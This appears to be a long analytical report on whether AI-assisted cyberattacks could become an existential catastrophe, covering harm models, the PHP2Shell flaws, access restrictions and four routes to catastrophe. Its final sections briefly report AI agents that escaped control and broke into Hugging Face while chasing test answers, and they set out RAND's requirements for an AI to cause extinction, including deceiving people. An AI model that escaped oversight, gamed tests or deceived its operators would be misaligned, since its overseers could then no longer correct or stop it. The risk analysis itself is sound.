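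Experts at a meeting reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) broadly agreed that more capable AI could speed up the spread of weapons of mass destruction if governments did not prepare. Their agreement shows that specialists take the argument seriously, but it adds no new evidence. Mitre's distinction between knowing how to do something and being able to do it is less reassuring for cyberattacks now that RAND's agents have completed practice attacks that novices using chatbots had failed to complete. The distinction still applies to weapons that somebody has to build by hand.

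A common reply is that most people who misuse AI want money, and that criminals avoid destroying their source of income. The South Korean ringleader, for example, needed companies that could still pay. There is some evidence that criminals think this way. After its ransomware led to the shutdown of a major American fuel pipeline in 2021, the DarkSide gang announced that it wanted to make money, not cause problems for society.

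But DarkSide said this only after the pipeline had closed. A gang that wants to preserve the economy can still misjudge what an attack will do. Each gang also keeps all of its ransom and bears almost none of the wider damage, so it has little reason to hold back for the other gangs' sake. The NCSC does not seem to expect criminals to spare essential services. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports the agency's warning that AI-powered ransomware is likely to hit British infrastructure by 2028.

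Criminal gangs want profit, so they are unlikely to try to bring down civilisation. But Mitre's argument is about anyone who might want such a weapon, including people like Asahara, who had no interest in preserving the economy.

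## How much harm AI adds and whether defenders keep pace

Knowing which attackers are likely to use AI does not show how much extra damage they will do with it. Risk analysts estimate this by splitting yearly harm into four factors and asking how AI changes each one:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose that 1,000 people each attempt a certain kind of attack 10 times a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $40,000. The expected harm is $20 million a year. The table changes one factor at a time and keeps the earlier changes. All the numbers are invented.

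| Change | Actors | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 10 | 5% | $40,000 | $20 million |
| More people try | 1,500 | 10 | 5% | $40,000 | $30 million |
| Each tries more often | 1,500 | 20 | 5% | $40,000 | $60 million |
| Attempts succeed more often | 1,500 | 20 | 10% | $40,000 | $120 million |
| Attackers also reach smaller victims | 1,500 | 20 | 10% | $30,000 | $90 million |

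Expected harm is 4.5 times as high, although no single factor more than doubled and one of them fell. If defenders' repairs then cut the chance of success from 10% to 2%, expected harm drops to $18 million, slightly less than before AI, even though attackers make three times as many attempts. So a rise in attempted attacks is weak evidence of a rise in harm.

### An attempt to fill in the numbers

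In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to nine kinds of attack. For each, they estimated the yearly losses if attackers gained little from AI, and the losses if attackers had unrestricted use of the best AI of October 2025. They sorted attackers into five tiers of "operational capacity", from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (the most capable states working on their top priorities).

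| Tier | Attack | Expected harm with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and email fraud | Largest increase |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought logins | Increase |
| OC2 | Stealing logins to sell | Increase |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Increase |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small companies | Increase |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large companies | Decrease |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Increase |
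| OC4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Increase |
| OC5 | Espionage | Decrease |

Human experts estimated AI's effect on only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small companies. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to give estimates, discuss them and revise them. For the other eight attacks, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible answers.

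On the one attack that both human and simulated experts estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase in harm, in places more than ten times as large. The two groups nearly agreed on probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, estimates that are 70% lower on two of them make the total 91% lower. The eight simulated results may therefore understate the increase considerably, although nobody knows whether the human experts were right.

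The largest estimated increase is for phishing, which is plausible because AI can research a target and write a convincing email. But the researchers tied their estimates to Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of technical skill that, as they acknowledge, don't measure the ability to deceive people.

The two decreases are harder to believe. The simulated experts argued that AI would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, and there is some evidence for this. Woodward and Rogoyski report that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work in the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, but also invented results, which the operators had to check. Yet a skilled group can stop using a tool that slows it down, so any reduction in the harm such groups do seems unlikely to last.

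Murray and colleagues think that part of the decrease comes from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities, the study used a distribution whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose the estimated harm from an attack without AI ranges from $1 million to $30 million, with $2 million most likely. The mean is $6.5 million. If a simulated expert's estimate with AI keeps $2 million as the most likely value but narrows the range to between $1 million and $5 million, the mean falls to about $2.3 million. Expected harm is then 64% lower, even though the estimate for a typical attack is unchanged.

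Newer models are more capable than the ones the study used. Its "state of the art" was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 55% of Cybench, and an OpenAI agent that completed 12.5% of BountyBench. If the length of task that AI can handle has kept doubling every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated, it has grown about eightfold in the 14 months since October 2025. Murray and colleagues also modelled an AI that could do every task in both tests, and their estimates of total harm were significantly higher. Today's best models are probably closer to that case than to the one in the table.

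A more basic limitation for the claim about novices is that the study leaves out attacks the researchers considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. If nobody in a group attempts an attack today, the number of actors is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using the example of script kiddies attacking a uranium-processing plant. Their method can estimate how much worse existing attacks become, but not how much harm will come from attacks that AI makes possible for novices for the first time. It also doesn't estimate rare disasters separately or account for safeguards on AI models and responses by defenders.

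### When both sides invest more

Researchers discuss the contest between attackers and defenders in terms of the offence–defence balance, a concept from military studies. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) quotes a definition based on how easy it is to attack compared with defending. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that other writers use the term for the amount of damage, or for how tempting it is to attack. It adds that deciding which side is ahead is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push the balance towards defence either way.

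Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that when attackers and defenders both invest more in cybersecurity, the extra investment tends to help attackers if the total is low and defenders if it is high (summarised in Murphy and Stone, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, 2025). Attackers can use any flaw the defender has missed, so at first each new flaw they find is likely to be useful. But a fixed system has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who invests enough could in principle find them all.

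In a simplified model, a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability x. On average, the attacker finds 100 × x × (1 − x) flaws that the defender misses.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws that only the attacker finds | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
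| 99.9% | 0.1 | About 10% |

The attacker's stock of usable flaws peaks when each side finds half of all flaws, and then shrinks. This matches Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument, but the last column shows that defenders stay exposed until they find nearly every flaw if a single one is enough to break in. AI could therefore help defenders for years before the typical attacker fails for lack of a usable flaw.

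The assumption that attackers and defenders search independently is also doubtful. People who run the same AI model on the same program tend to find the same flaws, which favours whoever runs it first. If defenders get a strong model several months early and fix the flaws it finds, attackers who later get an equally good model will find far fewer.

Real programs also keep changing. Murphy and Stone note that new features, new staff and even repairs can introduce flaws, so there are always more to find. They cite the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to give defenders more products to protect, and more complex ones.

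Some evidence suggests that defenders are benefiting from AI. In July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers knew about, and the developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe this case and also cite an IBM study in which organisations that used security AI extensively saved over $2 million per breach on average. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of AI, because organisations that can afford it are likely to be better protected in other ways.

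The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that programs that detect flaws can help both attackers and defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the political scientist Rebecca Slayton, who argues that the balance between attack and defence depends on the cost of building a capable organisation, which differs between actors. On that view, cybersecurity has no single balance, and a large technology company may be pulling ahead of its attackers while a local hospital falls behind.

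### Organisations that patch slowly

Murphy and Stone call organisations like the hospital "trailing-edge". Such organisations run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had trained any staff in cybersecurity during the past year.

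Murphy and Stone suggest that this neglect may have been a reasonable gamble. There were far more vulnerable companies than trained attackers, and an attacker would not spend a week of skilled work on a company that was unlikely to pay. AI makes the gamble worse because each attempt takes less skilled work and attacks begin sooner after a flaw is discovered. Even a company that catches up with today's best practice may then be too slow.

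The cases from 2026 support the argument about cost, with one reservation. If an attempt takes $2,000 of an expert's time and one in 12 succeeds, the attacker needs to make $24,000 from each success to break even. At $4 per attempt, which NorForge's researchers estimated for the attacks on online shops, the attacker needs only about $50. But the South Korean ringleader's known income was roughly $2.50 per organisation breached, so he would have lost money even at that price. Cheap attempts therefore expose small companies mainly to attackers who can turn access into money, or who don't want money.

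Murphy and Stone expect these companies to invest more only after suffering substantial damage. Attacks also harm other people, such as customers whose data is stolen, and the company rarely has to pay for that harm. A company could therefore underinvest even if it estimated its own risk correctly.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, a pair of flaws known as PHP2Shell tested defenders. The flaws were in PHP, a free programming language used by about 70% of websites. Both could, under the right conditions, let an outsider run programs on a server without logging in, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). A week before the emergency, Daubois's *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026) explained that a small group of volunteers and contractors handles PHP's security with limited time and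 money.

At least one of the PHP flaws was known before anyone discovered that it was dangerous. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's statement that AI found the problem before attackers did, but that statement leaves out this history. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, says a security audit found the flaw in 2024, when nobody knew how to use it to take over a server. PHP's engineers could not agree on a repair, and the work stalled and restarted for months. Their concerns included breaking existing software and giving attackers a new way to knock servers offline. The flaws drew serious attention only in August 2026, after an outside review by AI companies. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, adds that researchers at the security firm Calif had developed working attacks with some help from AI.

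The Foundation gave the repair to the largest web hosts before announcing it publicly. Technical details leaked before the release on 21 October, according to Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026), so the Foundation had to hurry at the end. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release, so somebody may have known about the flaws even earlier. Whittaker infers that a few highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

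Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity began shortly after the patch came out and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that, as of 26 October, there was no widespread exploitation and no public report of a breach at a real organisation. One laboratory had counted more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, and 171 of those addresses had moved beyond probing. A researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins, all on decoy servers that he had set up to favour the attacker. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its earlier statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws.

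At about the same time, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria thought that none of the publicly available attack programs worked. Calif and another security firm, Trail of Bits, apparently had working ones and kept them private. Attackers had five days, a published repair to study and capable AI models. An analyst at the security company watchTowr said that the whole industry was spending its AI budgets on the problem. Specialists with AI succeeded where hundreds of other people apparently failed, so skill still mattered a great deal on this task, even with AI.

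The result may not be the same every time. Whittaker thinks the coordinated release worked but also that "we got lucky", because these flaws were unusually hard to exploit. Sanabria cites research suggesting that public attack programs are a poor guide to what criminals have. A quiet break-in could also go unnoticed for months, and 26 October was only five days after the release.

Later accounts add more about the causes than about the damage. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, confirms the delay. The headline says that the attack "ravages servers", which is hard to reconcile with what Whittaker wrote in a review five days earlier, that a wave of mass hacks had largely been averted. On 23 November Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported a related flaw, so the October repair had not closed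 every route. On 3 December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted. The low damage does not settle the question, because the flaws could have been too hard to use or owners could have repaired their servers in time.

PHP's engineers knew about one of these flaws for two years without fixing it. They were short of people with the right expertise, and Whittaker reports that bug reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same. This complicates the legal scholar Peter Swire's view, described in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, that public knowledge of software helps defenders more than hackers, partly because it prompts programmers to fix flaws. If AI finds flaws faster than maintainers can repair them, the extra discoveries could help attackers more than defenders,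 at least for a while.

### What hurried repairs cost

Defending against PHP2Shell also did some damage. Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. According to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), the developer who published the repair did so at 6:30 a.m. after four hours of sleep. The repair seems to have worked, but tired people are more likely to make mistakes, and a mistake in PHP could have broken a large part of the web.

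In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike meant the update to help its software recognise new kinds of attack, not to repair a flaw. It sent the update to customers all at once, without giving them a chance to test it first.

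Patching in a hurry carries the same kind of risk. Organisations often test an update before installing it, because it may conflict with their other software. They have time for a few days of testing if attackers need two weeks to exploit a new flaw, but if attackers need only hours, they have to choose between installing an untested update and leaving the flaw open. A hospital or an airline could reasonably fear the untested update more. The harm formula at the start of this section leaves out damage from rushed updates, since it includes only damage from successful attacks.

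### Limiting who can use the strongest models

AI developers can try to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers while defenders prepare. To account for this, Murray and colleagues suggest including in the formula the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI. In the invented example, where AI adds $70 million of harm a year, safeguards that kept the AI from nine attackers in ten would reduce the added harm to roughly $7 million. Most of that protection disappears once an equally capable open-weight model is available, because almost anyone who can afford to run it has access.

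Anthropic uses all three main safeguards: restricted release, verified access and misuse detection. Guru and colleagues describe Project Glasswing, in which the company studies the cyber abilities of its most capable model before releasing it more widely. This gives defenders a head start. Open-weight models trail by roughly 4 to 7 months, and PHP's maintainers needed about two and a half months from the alarm in August to the release in October. So the head start is long enough to repair an important flaw if somebody finds it early and the maintainers prioritise it. It is probably too short for the organisations Murphy and Stone describe, which may not install the repair until long afterwards.

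Once an open-weight model matches a restricted one, withholding the restricted model achieves little. Developers can still restrict its successor, so defenders keep an advantage as long as the strongest closed models stay ahead. That advantage could disappear if progress slows. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that near a performance ceiling, a better model may give defenders little or no edge, and the outcome then depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence.

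Restrictions can also hurt defenders. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, on 12 June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, reportedly because someone had found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. The more widely used model returned internationally on 1 July. For nearly three weeks, companies outside the United States could not use it to look for flaws in their own systems, while anyone with an open-weight model could keep using it.

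Verified access is meant to avoid this kind of problem. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic uses its Cyber Verification Program to handle risky requests that could come from either an attacker or a defender, so that defenders can continue their work. Hugging Face needed something like this in July, when commercial models refused to help its staff investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Verification will remain useful after open-weight models catch up, because it can give defenders the newest models without giving them to everyone. It will be less useful to organisations with no security staff, because they have nobody to apply for access or act on what the model finds.

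A company can detect misuse only if it can see what its users do. Anthropic now blocks some requests as they arrive, including those for ransomware development and mass data theft, and its investigators ban accounts. Attackers who run an open-weight model themselves avoid these controls. Detection will still catch people who prefer a commercial service because it is stronger or easier to use, and careless novices may be overrepresented among them. Companies that rent out computing power or host open-weight models could also watch for misuse, but an attacker could move to whichever company checks least.

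Large web hosts can install repairs early whether or not attackers have AI. In the PHP case, hosts that installed the repair before 21 October protected customers who might have taken months to do it themselves, or who did not know they used PHP. But a host can do this only for software it manages, and PHP also runs in old routers, storage devices and office equipment that nobody updates centrally. Sanabria considers these devices a low risk as long as outsiders cannot reach them over the internet.

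## Whether a large cyberattack could become an existential catastrophe

A cyberattack could end humanity, or permanently ruin its prospects, only through its effect on something else that people depend on or fear. Writers have proposed four ways this could happen.

| Route | What would have to happen | What stands in the way | Who has studied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long failure of power, water and finance | Services fail across most of the world and nobody can restore them for years | Repair, varied equipment, manual operation | Infrastructure researchers, though seldom as a cause of extinction |
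| Nuclear war | A government misreads interference, or blames the wrong state, and launches | Human checks; many people would survive even a full exchange | RAND |
| Biological weapons | AI supplies missing expertise, and somebody makes and spreads a disease that reaches nearly everyone | Laboratory skill, materials, isolated communities | Biologists and AI companies, in trials with novices |
| An escaped AI system | A system that a careless user started resists shutdown and gains control of physical systems | Its need for computers; people trying to stop it; abilities it may lack | The *International AI Safety Report*; RAND |

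### How hard it is to kill everyone

In 2025 three RAND researchers tried to work out how AI could cause human extinction. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this. They did not examine whether AI would try to cause extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

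They concluded that even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors.

The team considered disease a plausible extinction threat, but it would have to kill almost everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors out of 8.2 billion, it would have to kill 99.99994%. Someone would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves when they heard about the outbreak.

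The team thinks ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, because people would move to wherever they could still live. Deliberately producing far more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but the production would have to be on an industrial scale and hidden from international monitoring.

From these scenarios the team derived four things an AI would need:

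1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
4. the ability to keep going without people to support it

An AI that lacked any of the four would fail. Society would collapse well before the last people died, so the AI would have to keep finding survivors long after the collapse. An agent running on rented computers would probably stop working once the electricity failed.

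The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND found the current risk of AI wiping out humanity on its own to be low. AI could still cause considerable devastation if somebody programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make the decisions.

A malicious novice could supply the first requirement, intent, but would contribute little to the other three. A careless user would lack even the intent, and Vermeer writes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. But he adds that somebody might create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. In that case, the accident would be building or releasing the system, which would then cause the catastrophe deliberately.

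RAND's team studied only extinction, not global catastrophes or the collapse of society. The finding that some people would survive a nuclear war is therefore reassuring about extinction, but it does not show that the survivors would rebuild.

### Long failure of power, water and finance

For a cyberattack to cause an existential catastrophe by disrupting essential services, those services would have to fail in most countries at about the same time, stay down long enough for hunger and disease to kill enormous numbers of people, and never recover.

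*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 226 sources on advanced AI and critical infrastructure for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Of these, 157 dealt with new abilities to attack or defend, and only 23 with how failures spread from one system to another. These counts measure the amount of published research, not how often such failures happen. But a cyberattack on infrastructure could threaten civilisation only if failures spread widely, so the existential claim depends on a subject that few of these sources cover.

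Thapa and colleagues attribute the shortage to the difficulty of observing failures that AI spreads between sectors. They warn that many operators may use the same AI model, so one fault could affect them all at once. Physical failures can take hours to spread, which gives operators time to respond, but automated decisions could spread a failure much faster. AI that operators installed as protection could also make a disturbance worse. These dangers all depend on how much control operators give to AI, so they could grow even if attackers became no more capable.

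Thapa and colleagues found much stronger evidence for AI that helps human attackers or automates part of an attack than for AI that compromises infrastructure on its own. Attackers still need to understand the industrial process and the particular site, though AI makes that knowledge easier to acquire.

Their literature search ended in January 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview took over Cooling Tower, the simulated network with industrial controls. Because the network was simulated, that result weakens their conclusion about independent attacks more than their conclusion about knowledge of real sites.

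The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts helped to prepare, is out of date on the same point. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in February that nobody had reported AI carrying out a real attack from start to finish. They attributed this to AI losing track of what it was doing and failing to recover from simple errors. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, and Miessler has listed attacks that AI ran on its own. Bengio and colleagues also concluded that nobody could tell whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. That conclusion has held up better, because it is still hard to separate AI's effect from other causes in the later counts.

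#### Why services come back

The worst cyberattacks so far have been expensive, but their victims recovered. In December 2015 Russian military hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and restored the supply within hours by switching the equipment by hand. After the NotPetya attack, Maersk rebuilt its computer systems in about ten days, and its chairman said staff had meanwhile handled about 80% of the usual volume manually.

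A cyberattack usually leaves power stations, ships and the people who know how to run them unharmed. A method that works on one manufacturer's equipment may not work on another's, so an attacker who wants to disable everything needs many different methods. Staff can also keep some services running manually while engineers repair the computers. These protections are weaker where companies have standardised their equipment or lost the staff who know how to work without computers.

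A simple model shows how much depends on repair. Suppose attackers disable a fixed share *a* of working sites each day, and crews restore a fixed share *r* of the disabled ones. The share out of service, D, settles where the two balance:

a(1 − D) = rD, which gives D = a ÷ (a + r)

But crews need power, fuel and telephones. If their speed falls in proportion to the share of sites still working, they restore only a fraction r(1 − D) of the disabled sites each day. The disabled share, D, then settles at a ÷ r, or at 100% if a is at least as large as r.

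| Working sites disabled each day | Disabled sites restored each day, at full speed | Out of service if repair is unaffected | Out of service if repair depends on working sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 33% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 100% |

The rates are invented. The dependence hardly matters under a light attack, but under a heavy one it raises the loss from half of all services to all of them. This is the best reason to fear that damage could compound.

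The model also assumes that attackers can keep up the same rate indefinitely. Real campaigns slow down as owners fix the flaws being exploited. The modelled campaign would also have to continue while destroying the power and networks it needed to spread, and it could not reach any site that engineers had disconnected and were running by hand.

A power failure that lasted months could kill millions of people. Ten million deaths would count as a global catastrophe, but that is only about 0.12% of the world's population. Losing electricity would probably not cause human extinction, since hundreds of millions of people live without it today and everyone did until the nineteenth century. A permanent collapse of civilization is harder to rule out, but nobody has explained why survivors with tools, books and undamaged machines would never restore power.

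### Interference that leads to nuclear war

An attacker on this route would need far less destructive power, because governments already have the weapons. Interference could make a government believe an attack was under way or that it was about to lose the ability to respond. A government could also blame a rival for something a private individual did.

Early-warning systems have produced false alarms without being hacked. In November 1979, a training exercise on American warning computers looked like a massive Soviet attack. Officers had a few minutes to check the satellites and radars, which showed no attack, and the alarm ended. This is evidence that careless use of a computer can cause a nuclear alert and that independent sources of information can stop one.

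A novice may be more likely to contribute to an existential catastrophe by causing a government to blame the wrong attacker. During a military crisis, a government as unsure of the culprit as the South Korean police were after the bank attacks might not have weeks to investigate. But governments have shown restraint after very large attacks. The United States, for example, responded to NotPetya with sanctions. To lead to catastrophe this way, a novice's attack would therefore need to be much more alarming than NotPetya or come at an exceptionally bad moment.

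According to RAND's summary, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an article by its researchers, identifies possible paths from AI to war but advises people not to worry much about them. The article covers AI's influence on international politics, a much broader subject than one person's cyberattack, so it offers only indirect reassurance that such an attack wouldn't lead to war.

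A nuclear war that followed a cyberattack would be a global catastrophe by any definition. According to RAND's analysis, it would probably not cause human extinction, and whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on whether humanity recovered.

### AI help with biological weapons

The biological route is part of the dispute even though it need not involve a cyberattack, because the same people would have access to the same models. It is also the only one of the four routes on which researchers have run large experiments with novices. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree.

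*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together stand in for making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core workflow.

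Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on questions and programming tasks that required no laboratory. Accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for those with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer. On three of the four tests with results from experts, novices with AI did better than experts without it.

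| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| People | 153 | 57 |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Anthropic models | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; Opus 4.1 in the last week | Claude 3.7 Sonnet; Opus 4 from about halfway |
| Google models | Gemini 2.5 series | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini Deep Research |
| OpenAI models | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series; GPT-5 in the last weeks | o3, o4-mini |
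| With AI | 5.2% finished | Over 17% correct |
| Internet only | 6.6% finished | About 5% correct |

Participants in the computer-based study could also use some other models, but the models in the two studies overlap so much that they can hardly explain the difference. The tasks explain more of it, because laboratory work requires somebody to carry out a correct answer by hand, notice when something has gone wrong and try again, while a question on a screen requires only the answer. Participants in both arms of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it let them watch somebody do the work.

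The studies also counted different things. The trial's main result counted only people who completed the whole workflow, so it misses some partial progress. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people completed the workflow that, if AI had doubled the odds of completing it, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from the AI of mid-2025 but weak evidence against a moderate one.

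A third explanation is that the models' advice was often wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the trial's transcripts with colleagues from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They found frequent errors in the advice, and found that 2026 models gave better advice. Better chatbots would not help novices much if they failed only because they lacked practical skill, but if they failed partly because of bad advice, newer models could already have removed some of the obstacle and the reassuring result may not last.

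*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience as a safeguard, because some misuse requires only basic skills. The trial gives this argument some support, since novices did better at one of the supposedly difficult tasks than Hong and colleagues had expected, even without AI. But hardly anyone completed the whole sequence, and the trial provided the laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain.

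#### What the trial did to estimates of risk

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the trial's outcome. The median prediction was that 27% of participants would finish with AI and 12% without it. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%.

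The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the results. They had said beforehand that they would put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, with 25% finishing instead of 5%. In their view, the ability of novices matters, but much of the risk comes from other sources.

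These are informed guesses, and before the results the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%. They also concern an outbreak far below the existential level, since 100,000 deaths is a hundredth of the 10 million that marks a global catastrophe.

#### Newer evidence on biology

In February, Bengio and colleagues called the evidence on biological uplift mixed. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of experts on a test of solving virology problems, and several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Bengio and colleagues were still waiting for a study funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which was almost certainly the laboratory trial that came out the same month. The trial included o3, and it showed that a model that outscores experts on a test may still give beginners little help in the laboratory.

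Later work suggests that the February assessment may now understate what AI can do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work, but also cites evidence that current models can give accurate guidance through the kind of work the trial modelled. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents can now run some biological design software by themselves, so a wider range of people could use it and experts can explore many more designs.

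Nobody has yet published a full laboratory trial with these newer systems. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans using either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3. The plans written with Beam scored lower. The trial only compared the two models, and nobody tested the plans, so it cannot show how much either model would help in practice. Reflection says laboratory trials are under way.

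The published cases of worrying use also involve trained people. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, all involving scientists who used Claude. An expert needs less help than a novice and can tell good advice from bad, so AI may increase the danger from experts more than from novices. Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest that laboratory skill still matters for novices, though automated laboratories could change that.

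### An AI system that escapes control

On the fourth route, somebody starts an AI system carelessly and then nobody can stop it. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for cases in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions:

- The system is capable enough to undermine human control.
- It tends to use those capabilities in harmful ways.
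- People deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

They judged in February that AI showed early signs of the capabilities needed for loss of control, but not at a sufficient level. Experts disagreed widely about the danger. Some considered human extinction plausible, while others thought that AI would never become capable enough or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

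The escapes at OpenAI later in the year came closer to these conditions than anything Bengio and colleagues could describe. But the agents were trying to get test answers, not to survive, and OpenAI's staff could switch them off, although regaining control was slow and embarrassing.

A system that copied itself onto other people's machines would be harder to stop. The size of the strongest open-weight models would limit where it could run, though attackers have already used stolen cloud computers for this purpose. Cloud companies would notice some of the stolen computing, and defenders could use their own AI to look for the copies.

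An AI system that could survive on the internet would still be far from able to destroy humanity. To meet RAND's other requirements, it would also have to adopt a destructive goal, gain control of physical systems, deceive people and keep running after the power stations had lost their staff. A careless hobbyist could cause such a catastrophe only by releasing a system with all these abilities before any laboratory had noticed and responded to them.

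*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as one for emergency planners. It advises governments and developers to build strong safety cultures and design security into systems from the start. This advice would have helped OpenAI, but it would do less about a hobbyist with a downloaded model, who has no safety team and may not know that anything has gone wrong.

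### Why a sceptic would reject the claim

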